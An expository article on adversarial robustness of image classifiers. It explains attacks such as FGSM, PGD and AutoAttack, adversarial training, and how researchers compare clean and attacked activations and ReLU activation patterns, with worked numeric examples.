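# Analysing neural network activation patterns to understand and improve adversarial robustness

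## Adversarial examples and the activations inside a network

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. In image recognition, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice, yet a neural network that labelled the original image correctly mislabels the altered one. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. They can study the failure by counting how many altered images a network still labels correctly. They can also compare the network's activations, the numbers that its internal units output, for the original and altered images.

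Both approaches go back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which gave adversarial examples their name and also examined what single units inside a network respond to. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the practice of fooling classifiers back to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by editing the e-mails. The surprise in the 2013 paper was how small a change was enough. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, about half were still classified correctly even though the digits were hardly readable. A deliberate perturbation roughly sixteen times smaller reduced accuracy to zero, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size.

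### Layers, channels and logits

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The numbers pass through a series of layers. In the plainest kind of layer, every unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the total. Training consists of adjusting the weights and constants. In many image networks the simple function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. For a whole layer with input $x$, weights $W$ and constants $b$, the activations are

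$$h = \max(0,\; Wx + b).$$

A ReLU unit with a positive total input, such as 1.7, outputs that total and counts as on. If the total is negative, such as −0.4, the unit outputs 0 and counts as off. The network's activation pattern for an input lists a one for each ReLU unit that is on and a zero for each that is off. Inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, within which each network output is a fixed weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

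A convolutional network instead slides a small grid of weights across the picture and computes a weighted sum at every position. The resulting map of numbers is called a channel. Szegedy and colleagues attacked AlexNet, a network for the ImageNet photograph collection. Its first layer has 96 channels, each computed from patches of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. Channels in later layers are computed from the maps in the layer before. "Unit" can mean either a single neuron or a whole channel.

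The last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit. If $h$ now stands for the activations just before that layer, the logit for class $c$ is $z_c = w_c \cdot h$ (plus a constant in most networks), where $w_c$ is the row of weights for that class. The network's answer is the class with the largest logit. There are often more classes than activations in $h$. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) gives the example of ResNet-18, a common ImageNet classifier that computes 1,000 logits from 512 activations. The softmax turns logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and training lowers the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the right class. This loss is close to zero when the network assigns nearly all the probability to $y$, and it grows without limit as $p_y$ falls toward zero.

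To succeed, an attack on the input must therefore change which logit is largest, and it can do that only by changing the activations between the input and the logits.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Take an image $x$ with right answer $y$, and a classifier $f$ that gets it right. In the formulation that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use, an altered image $x'$ is an adversarial example if

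$$f(x') \neq y, \qquad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^d,$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image. The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the last condition keeps $x'$ a valid picture. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, a targeted one only with a class that the attacker chose in advance.

The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure the change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. Image files usually store each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 8, about 3% of the range, in any number of pixels. For example, a value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136.

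Under an $\ell_2$ budget, how far an attacker can move one value depends on how much the other values change. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. A usual $\ell_2$ budget for these images is 0.5, which lets an attacker move every value by a little over two steps out of 255, or a single value by half its range.

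These budgets are conventions. *Auto-ART* (2026) traces the 8/255 benchmark on CIFAR-10 to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The usual budget is 4/255 for ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST, whose nearly black-and-white digits stay legible even under such a large change. The formula doesn't include a human's judgement of the image, so it relies on $\varepsilon$ being small enough that the right answer stays $y$. Mądry and colleagues show that this fails if the attacker may change every pixel by more than half its range, because every image can then become the same uniform grey and no classifier could tell them apart.

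A real attacker has no reason to stay inside a norm ball, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that this setting is highly limited. They defend it by arguing that a network that fails here will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. But a network that does well here may still fail against those attackers, so a good score is much weaker evidence of robustness than a bad score is of vulnerability.

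### How the attacks search

Random testing is a poor way to find such inputs. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, the chance of seeing a failure in a million trials is less than 0.1%. Attackers use the gradient instead. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight, and the same calculation applied to the pixels gives how much a small change in each pixel value would change the loss.

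The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this once. It keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss $L$:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

with $\theta$ for the network's weights. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, this single step made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the images.

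One large step works badly when the loss surface curves, because the best direction at the start may no longer be the best a short way along. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which for the $\ell_\infty$ norm clips any value outside the budget back to its edge. The search often starts from a random point inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack and tested it against several attacks with the same budget. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, is therefore hard to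 interpret without knowing which attack was used.

PGD also leaves choices to whoever runs it, and a careless choice flatters the defence. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove the choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size as it goes;
- the same search, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss made from ratios of differences between logits. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant changes none of the network's decisions but can round the cross-entropy gradient to zero, a case of gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples remain;
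- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer;
- Square Attack, which ignores gradients altogether, tries random changes and keeps the ones that help.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 networks from published defence papers and found lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one, with a drop of more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack has since become the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's main leaderboard. Its result is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a fifth attack might succeed on an image where these four failed.

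### Training against the attack

The defence that has held up best is to train on the attacks themselves. Mądry and colleagues wrote this adversarial training as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the current network's loss, while the outer minimisation represents the trainer, who looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. In practice, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD against the current network to perturb a batch of images, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. The trainer repeats this for each batch, computing new attacks every time.

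Robustness depends heavily on the strength of the attack used during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an even mix of clean and FGSM images, which cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when Mądry and colleagues later trained with FGSM at larger perturbation limits, the networks learned to handle that narrow family of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD. Network size also matters, since small networks trained against PGD sometimes put every image in the same class.

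Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The CIFAR-10 architecture that reached 87.3% clean accuracy with it can reach 95.2% with normal training. Later work has narrowed the gap. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) combines adversarial training with internal representations from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, and reports 93.17% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 67.86% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet at 4/255, a Swin-L transformer scores 79.7% clean and 62.3% under AutoAttack, the strongest result among the four classifiers that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) chose for *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. On CIFAR-10, however, an invisible or nearly invisible change still turns a right answer into a wrong one for about a quarter of the test images.

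### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, the changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. The norm and the budget define the allowed changes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the usual definitions for levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

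FGSM and PGD need white-box access because they compute gradients through the network, while Square Attack only needs to query it. An attacker without white-box access can also train a stand-in network and attack that, producing images that may fool the target network too. Mądry and colleagues tested their robust CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD. Its accuracy was 50.0% when the attacker used the network itself, 64.2% when the attacker used a separately trained copy, and 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on clean images, when the attacker used a stand-in trained only on natural images.

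An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and designs an attack around it. NIST counts this under white-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues treat it as the only case worth much attention, following cryptographers, who have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the method, because methods do not stay secret. This is a problem for defences that watch or reshape activations, because an attacker with full access can read the same activations as the defender and include them in the quantity that PGD optimises.

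### Why look inside

Robust accuracy shows how often a network fails under a given attack, but not which layer the trouble starts in or whether two failures have the same cause. Two networks that both score reasonably well may also have learned different categories. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, partly because exactly one classifier in a pair can match each choice, so the pair must average 50%. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

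Activations offer a more detailed view, because the perturbation changes them at every layer. It is tiny at the input by construction but large enough at the logits to change the answer, so it must grow somewhere in between. Serban and colleagues illustrate the result with two pictures of a car that look alike, although the activations for the attacked one lie close to those for a dog. Szegedy and colleagues had made a first attempt to locate the growth by computing, for each layer of AlexNet, an upper bound on how much the layer could amplify a perturbation. The bound was 2.75 for the first layer and 10 for the second, so the instability could begin very early, but a large bound does not show that any actual attack reaches it.

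Examining a network's activations can also test explanations of why adversarial examples work. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks fail because they behave too much like linear functions, so that many tiny input changes add up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) takes this to predict that a clean image and its FGSM copy share a linear region, which accuracy figures could not test. It reports that the two lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the field still lacks an explanation, based on internal representations, that predicts which perturbations will succeed. Their candidate is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

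Researchers first record the activations for clean inputs and for their attacked copies, then measure how much the two differ and how small an input change can switch units on or off. Next, they locate the units that carry the difference to the logits and try to explain why the difference grew. They then intervene by training the network to keep its activations steady, screening out suspicious inputs, or proving that no input change within the allowed size can alter the network's prediction. Finally, they test the defence against an attacker who knows how it works.

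## Recording activations and comparing clean with attacked inputs

Anyone with white-box access to a network can easily run a clean image and its attacked copy through it, record one layer's outputs for each, and compare them. The result depends on which layer, images and definition of "active" the researcher chooses, and these choices differ between published studies.

### Choosing the layer, the images and the unit

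Work on convolutional networks usually starts with layers close to the output. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for browsing attacked images alongside the channels that respond to them. It covers only the last convolutional layer, where channels tend to respond to recognisable things such as a cat's head or a car wheel, while early channels respond to colours and lines. Only a pooling step and one layer of weights separate these last-layer channels from the logits, so a change in a channel directly affects the class scores. However, measurements at the last layer cannot show where the change began.

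Li and colleagues also filtered their images, attacking only the 8,200 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that their ResNet-18 labelled correctly. They used seven steps of PGD at 8/255 and kept only the successful attacks, which was all of them. Clean activations are a poor baseline when the network already misclassifies the image, and including failed attacks would average images whose label changed with images whose label didn't. With an adversarially trained network, however, dropping failures leaves only the images that the network handles worst, so it is safest to report results with and without the failed attacks.

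A channel outputs a whole map of numbers, and most studies reduce it to one by averaging over the map's $H \times W$ positions:

$$a_k(x) = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{i=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{W} f_k(i,j),$$

where $f_k(i,j)$ is the output of channel $k$ at one position. The last layer of ResNet-18 has 512 channels, so each image becomes a list of 512 numbers. The averaging discards position. If the activation moves from the left half of the map to the right half and its total stays the same, $a_k$ does not change.

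The unit of comparison is different for vision transformers, which cut the image into patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and add one extra token, the CLS token, from which the classifier computes its answer. Researchers compare the CLS token, the patch tokens or single neurons inside a layer.

### Two controls

A study that finds a difference between clean and attacked activations should rule out two simple explanations. First, any change to the pixels moves the activations somewhat, even if it wasn't designed to fool the network. The control for this is random noise of the same size as the attack, measured in the same norm. Second, an image that the network assigns to a different class will have different activations anyway, because those differences are how the network tells classes apart. The control for this is a set of natural images from the class that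 the network wrongly predicts.

Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, ran 100 images of each digit through three small MNIST networks and found that images of the same digit activated mostly the same neurons, while different digits activated different ones. An attack that makes a network classify a 3 as an 8 should therefore change which neurons are active.

They also added random noise, within 8/255, to CIFAR-10 images and measured how much the neurons' outputs changed. The noise lowered a normally trained network's accuracy only from 95.0% to 93.5%, while PGD reduced it to zero. Yet the noise changed this network's activations far more than those of two adversarially trained networks. A normally trained network's activations are therefore more sensitive even to random noise, and only changes beyond those caused by noise can be attributed to the attack.

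### Three statistics

Take $N$ clean images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and their attacked copies $x_1', \dots, x_N'$. The mean magnitude of channel $k$ is its average pooled activation,

$$m_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_k(x_i),$$

which the researcher computes once for the clean images and once for the attacked ones. The activation frequency is the share of images on which the channel exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

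$$q_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[a_k(x_i) > \tau\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, set $\tau$ at 1% of the largest activation among all the channels. This is a stricter test than whether a ReLU outputs more than zero. The threshold also moves with the network's own maximum, so they warn against comparing frequencies across models.

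Neuron sensitivity comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*. It is the average absolute change between each clean image and its own attacked copy:

$$\sigma_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{HW} \big\| f_k(x_i) - f_k(x_i') \big\|_1.$$

The double bars with subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences over all positions in the map. Because the subtraction happens before any averaging, sensitivity registers activation that moves from one side of the map to the other, as well as rises and falls that would cancel in the mean.

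### A worked example with four channels

Suppose a layer has four channels, and an attack changes their pooled activations as follows. The last column shows the change divided by the clean value.

| Channel | Clean | Attacked | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 29 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | undefined |

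The mean over the four channels rises only from 0.63 to 0.68, because the fall in channel 1 cancels most of the rise in the others. The number of active channels, however, doubles. Two channels exceed the clean image's 1% threshold of 0.02, and all four exceed the attacked image's threshold of 0.016. Sensitivity is highest for channel 1, which was the strongest in the clean image and which the attack weakened. The relative change is by far the largest for channel 3 and is undefined for channel 4, because its clean value is zero.

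To find which channel changed the answer, we also need the weights of the last layer. Say the logit of the right class equals channel 1, and the logit of the wrong class is three times channel 3 plus four times channel 4. The right class falls from 2.0 to 1.6 and the wrong class rises from 0.03 to 1.7, so the network picks the wrong class. The gap between the two logits has changed by 2.07. Channel 3 accounts for 0.87 of that, channel 4 for 0.80, and the "most sensitive" channel 1 for only 0.40. Li and colleagues rank channels by activation times weight for this reason. They also found the ranking more stable when they compared the typical range of values for each class instead of a single pair of images.

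The threshold also needs care. At 20% of the maximum, two channels count as active in both versions of the example, so the effect disappears. A single very large activation can hide the effect even at 1%. If a fifth channel reads 100 for both images, the threshold becomes 1.0, and only channel 1 and the new channel exceed it, before and after the attack. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, show that this can happen in practice. Language models were already known to have a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and Fahradyan and colleagues found such activations in vision transformers and a ResNet-18 as well.

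One way around the problem is to give each channel its own threshold, so that a very large activation in another channel doesn't affect it. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) counts a position in a channel's map as active if its value is in the top 5% for that channel over the whole dataset.

### Attacked images use the channels more evenly

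Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10, each once normally and once adversarially, and attacked the test images with 20 steps of PGD. They pooled the 512 channels of the penultimate layer. In the normally trained networks, activation magnitudes were generally higher for attacked images than for clean ones. Adversarial training narrowed this gap by lowering the activations on attacked images.

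To measure frequency, Bai and colleagues counted how often each channel in ResNet-18 was active on test images of one class. Clean images used some channels often and others rarely. The attack made channel use more even, with the frequently used channels active less often and the rarely used ones more often. Other classes showed the same pattern. After adversarial training, the clean and attacked profiles were similar, but attacked images still activated a block of rarely used channels, roughly those ranked 350 to 500. Bai and colleagues conclude that adversarial training fixes the high magnitudes but not the overly uniform use of channels. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes several later training methods that start from the same idea of fragile channels.

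The researchers found the same pattern on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and in a much deeper ResNet-152 on 5,900 ImageNet photographs of dogs, under an attack budget of 16/255. Adversarial training again narrowed the gap in ResNet-152 but did not close it. They also tried thresholds of 0.5%, 1% and 5% on adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18, which added some noise but did not change the general shape of the results.

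However, the frequency profile can flatten even if no single image activates more channels, because it pools many images and PGD normally accepts any wrong class. Suppose each of a network's ten classes has its own 50 channels. Clean images of class 0 always activate the same 50. After the attack, the images scatter evenly over the other nine classes, so each of the other 450 channels is active about 11% of the time. This makes the profile much flatter, although each image still activates exactly 50 channels. Bai and colleagues compare attacked images only with clean images of the same original class, so their plots cannot separate this scattering from a real spread of activation within each image. Adding natural images of the wrongly predicted classes to the comparison would help to separate the two, as would counting the active channels per image.

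When Li and colleagues plotted the penultimate-layer activations of attacked CIFAR-10 images in two dimensions, the images formed large clusters by wrongly predicted class, with smaller clusters by true class inside them. This suggests that much of the change in activations is a move toward the wrong class's usual pattern, though some trace of the true class remains.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, examined individual inputs to toy networks that compress 100 known features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. A clean input activated few features, while an attacked one activated many at once. After adversarial training, both kinds of input activated few. The attack therefore spread activation across features within a single input, though these were tiny networks that reconstruct inputs rather than classify them.

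### Sensitive channels and the wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the units that change most also push the network toward its mistake. They used targeted PGD to attack VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes. They ranked the units in the penultimate layer by sensitivity and by contribution, which is the unit's activation on the attacked image times its weight for the wrong class. They then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

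On CIFAR-10 the correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across the ten target classes and averaged 0.428. On ImageNet it exceeded 0.35 for more than 85% of the classes and 0.40 for more than half. The link appears in two architectures and two datasets, but it is moderate. Squaring 0.428 gives 0.18, so a unit's rank on one list accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in its rank on the other.

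Even that may overstate the case, because a unit with large activations has more room to change and also contributes more through any given positive weight, so activation size alone could produce some of the correlation. The contribution score also doesn't account for the unit's activation before the attack. If channel 1 in the worked example had a positive weight for the wrong class, it would get a high contribution score even though its fall from 2.0 to 1.6 lowered that class's logit. To find out which units matter, researchers have to change them and see how the output changes.

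In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared the most sensitive units for ten target classes. The lists were very similar across classes in early layers, which fits the usual view that these layers respond to edges and textures shared by all classes. In late layers the lists differed a lot, so a list of sensitive units from a late layer is specific to its target class.

### Suppression and promotion

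An attack can weaken the evidence for the right class, strengthen the evidence for a wrong one, or do both. In the worked example, the fall of channel 1 is the first effect and the rise of channels 3 and 4 is the second. Xu and colleagues measured the mix of these effects, but they classified parts of the image perturbation rather than units inside the network.

They cut the image into squares of 13 by 13 pixels and removed the perturbation from one square at a time. Let $d_0$ be how far the right class's logit recovers when the perturbation in a square disappears, and $d_t$ how far the target class's logit drops. They then computed

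$$r = \log_2 \frac{d_t}{d_0}.$$

If $r$ is above 1, the square promotes the target more than twice as strongly as it suppresses the correct class, and Xu and colleagues call it promotion-dominated. If $r$ is below −1, the square is suppression-dominated, and between the two it is balanced. For example, if cleaning one square lowers the target's logit by 4 and raises the correct class's logit by 1, then $r = 2$ and the square is promotion-dominated. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-offs at ±1 are a convenience.

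In an attack that changed the predicted label from "badger" to "computer", most squares promoted the target. In another, from "Japanese spaniel" to "bullfrog", the suppressing squares lay on the dog's face. Suppression alone seems to require larger distortions. When Xu and colleagues allowed an attack from "flatworm" to "knot" to change only the region that supported the correct class, the largest distortion in the image grew from 0.25 to 1.2. These single images were chosen to illustrate the method, so they show that all three types occur but give little idea of how common each one is.

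Xu and colleagues then looked for the same effect inside ResNet-152. They labelled each unit by what it responds to, using a dataset that marks which pixels show which objects, parts, colours and so on. In an attack from "table lamp" to "studio couch", lamp units in the last block responded less and sofa units responded more. They also measured each unit's sensitivity as the change in its active positions under the top-5% threshold. The most sensitive units matched human concepts better than randomly chosen units did, and the difference was significant at the 5% level in most tests. The link was stronger in deep layers.

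The mean magnitude can be a weak signal because suppression lowers some activations while promotion raises others, and the average reflects only the net change.

### How depth, attack strength and training change the picture

To compare layers whose activations differ in scale, Zhang and colleagues compute a sensitivity ratio, which is each unit's change divided by the size of its clean activation, as in the last column of the table above. In a normally trained VGG-16 under PGD at 8/255, the average ratio for the most sensitive units rose from 1.18 at the tenth convolutional layer to 1.88 at the thirteenth. In the adversarially trained version, it rose from 0.42 to 0.66. For these units, a tiny change in the pixels therefore changed activations by more than their clean size in the normal network, but by less in the robust one.

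The ratios measured just after each ReLU are far higher. At the twelfth layer, for instance, the ratio jumps from 1.54 to 20.59, because the ReLU sets many clean activations to zero and so shrinks the denominator. Channel 3's relative change of 29 in the worked example has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ReLUs amplify the error, but a ReLU can't widen the gap between two numbers. It leaves 1.7 and 0.9 0.8 apart, and it brings 1.7 and −0.4 closer together, from 2.1 apart to 1.7. The comparison between convolutional layers is much safer evidence that the perturbation grows with depth.

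In the normally trained network, the sensitivity ratio for random noise peaked at the third layer, dropped sharply and then climbed again, whereas the ratio for PGD grew layer by layer. This suggests that early layers react strongly to noise and the next ones filter out part of it, but don't filter out an attack. The noise is a looser control than it could be, because it came from a standard set of corrupted images at five preset severities that weren't matched to the attack's budget.

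A larger budget changes the activations more, but in the normal network the effect soon levels off. At the thirteenth layer, the normal network's ratio was 1.08 at a budget of 1/255 and less than doubled when the budget grew eightfold, while the adversarially trained network's ratio rose sixfold, from 0.11 to 0.66. This may be partly because small budgets were enough to fool the normal network on most images, since its accuracy was down to 20.6% at 2/255 and 2.5% at 4/255. Measuring at 8/255 therefore compares a network that fails on nearly every image with one that still gets 37% of them right. It would be fairer to measure at several budgets, including the smallest one that changes the prediction for each image.

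The number of attack steps also affects the recorded activations. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) measured how much each layer's activations changed between steps of an iterative attack on a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The changes shrank as the attack went on, at different rates in different layers, and were markedly smaller in an adversarially trained network.

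### Vision transformers

The difference between clean and attacked activations also grows with depth in transformers. Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, made 500 pairs of clean and attacked ImageNet images for ViT-B, a 12-layer transformer. They compared the CLS tokens by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity stayed high in the first three layers, declined gradually through the middle six and fell sharply in the last three.

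They also scored each neuron by its activation times its gradient and selected the top 2% for each image. In late layers, 60–70% of the attacked image's top neurons were not among the clean image's. This share was low in early layers and dropped again at the very end of the network.

Some of the divergence in the later layers is by design, because the attack explicitly pushes the final representation toward that of a chosen target image. The 60–70% figure is hard to judge without knowing how much turnover random noise of the same size would cause, since small changes in ranking can alter a top-2% list.

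Whether attacks raise activation magnitudes, as Bai and colleagues observed, depends on the model. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports the largest activation in each layer for several pretrained vision transformers. Attacks made this activation much smaller in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. They made it larger in DeiT-III, but the gap between clean and attacked inputs was narrower there and mostly confined to the last few layers.

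Fahradyan and colleagues followed networks through training and found that massive activations and robust accuracy rose together, so large activations do not by themselves indicate weakness.

Accuracy on altered images can improve without activations becoming steadier. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, trained a vision transformer further on blurred or noisy photographs. Despite the title, these are ordinary corruptions and involve no attacker. Accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. They then compared each clean image with its blurred copy using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The similarity between the two was almost the same before and after the extra training. The fine-tuned network did reach the right class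 in earlier layers, but the distance between clean and altered activations near the output did not reveal this change.

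## Measuring how easily a perturbation changes which neurons are on

A ReLU neuron switches on or off when its total input crosses zero, and this changes the formula the network computes. A fall from 1.7 to 1.6 lowers the neuron's output but leaves the formula unchanged. Researchers therefore measure how close an input is to such switches and how many occur as an attack changes the input to produce a wrong answer.

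### Each activation pattern gives one affine map

Take a network with two hidden layers. For one input, write the states of the neurons in layer $\ell$ as a matrix $D_\ell$, with a one on the diagonal for each neuron that is on and zeros everywhere else. Applying the ReLU to this input has the same effect as multiplying by $D_\ell$, so the output is

$$f(x) = W_3 D_2\big(W_2 D_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3.$$

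As long as no neuron switches on or off, every matrix in this expression is constant, so it simplifies to an affine map, $f(x) = Ax + c$.

The inputs that share a pattern also form a convex polytope, so a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. A first-layer neuron with weights $w$ and constant $b$ is on wherever $w \cdot x + b > 0$, which is one side of a flat boundary. With the first-layer states fixed, the total input of every second-layer neuron is affine in $x$, so each of these neurons adds another flat boundary. Daroczy (2020), in *Tangent Space Sensitivity and Distribution of Linear Regions in ReLU Networks*, calls this polytope an activation region and reserves "linear region" for a set of inputs on which the network computes one affine map. The two differ only when neighbouring patterns give the same map, and the merged set then need not be convex.

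The distance from an input to a first-layer neuron's boundary depends on the norm:

$$\mathrm{dist}_2 = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad \mathrm{dist}_\infty = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ version divides by the sum of the absolute weights, because moving each input value by $\delta$, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, changes the total by $\delta \|w\|_1$. For a deeper neuron, the gradient of its total input replaces $w$. The smallest of these distances over all neurons is exactly the distance to the edge of the region. For neurons whose boundaries are further away, the formula is only an estimate, because a deeper neuron's boundary bends wherever an earlier neuron switches on or off.

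### A network with two neurons

Consider a network with two inputs and two neurons,

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

and the score $s = h_1 - 4h_2$. The network answers "class A" if $s$ is positive and "class B" otherwise. Its four patterns give four formulas for the score:

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| on | off | $x_1 - x_2$ |
| on | on | $4 - 3x_1 - 5x_2$ |
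| off | on | $4 - 4x_1 - 4x_2$ |
| off | off | $0$ |

At the input (0.6, 0.3) the neurons' totals are 0.3 and −0.1, so $h_1$ is on, $h_2$ is off, and the score is 0.3, which gives class A. In this region the score is $x_1 - x_2$. Lowering $x_1$ and raising $x_2$ by 0.15 each brings the score to zero, so under the local map the nearest error is at an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.15.

However, $h_2$ has a much closer boundary. Its total is −0.1 and its absolute weights add up to 2, so it switches on at a distance of 0.05, at the point (0.65, 0.35). Beyond that point, the score falls when both inputs rise. Raising both by $\delta$ gives a score of $0.7 - 8\delta$, which reaches zero at $\delta = 0.0875$. The nearest error is therefore at less than 60% of the distance calculated from the local map.

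An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can miss the error at (0.7, 0.4), which is within the budget and has a score of −0.1. The gradient at the clean input (0.6, 0.3) is (1, −1), so a gradient step goes to (0.5, 0.4), where the score is 0.1 and the answer is still class A. More PGD steps from the clean input end in the same corner, because the gradient stays the same. Random starting points help because $h_2$ is already on in one eighth of the allowed square, and from there the gradient leads straight to (0.7, 0.4). Ten random starts would find the error about 74% of the time. This is a small case of gradient masking, because the gradient carries no information about a neuron that is off.

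### Counting switches along an attack

Even in real networks with thousands of neurons, the switches along a straight line are easy to find. Each first-layer total changes at a constant rate along the line, so it crosses zero at most once. If the total is $q$ at the start and $r$ at the end, any crossing happens a fraction $-q/(r-q)$ of the way along. For example, on the line from (0.6, 0.3) to (0.7, 0.4), the total of $h_2$ goes from −0.1 to 0.1 and crosses zero halfway.

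Sotoudeh and Thakur turned this into an exact algorithm in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. The algorithm cuts the line wherever a first-layer neuron turns on or off, then does the same for the next layer within each piece. On average, a line from an all-black image to a CIFAR-10 test image had about 2,600 linear pieces in the smallest of three networks and about 14,000 in the largest.

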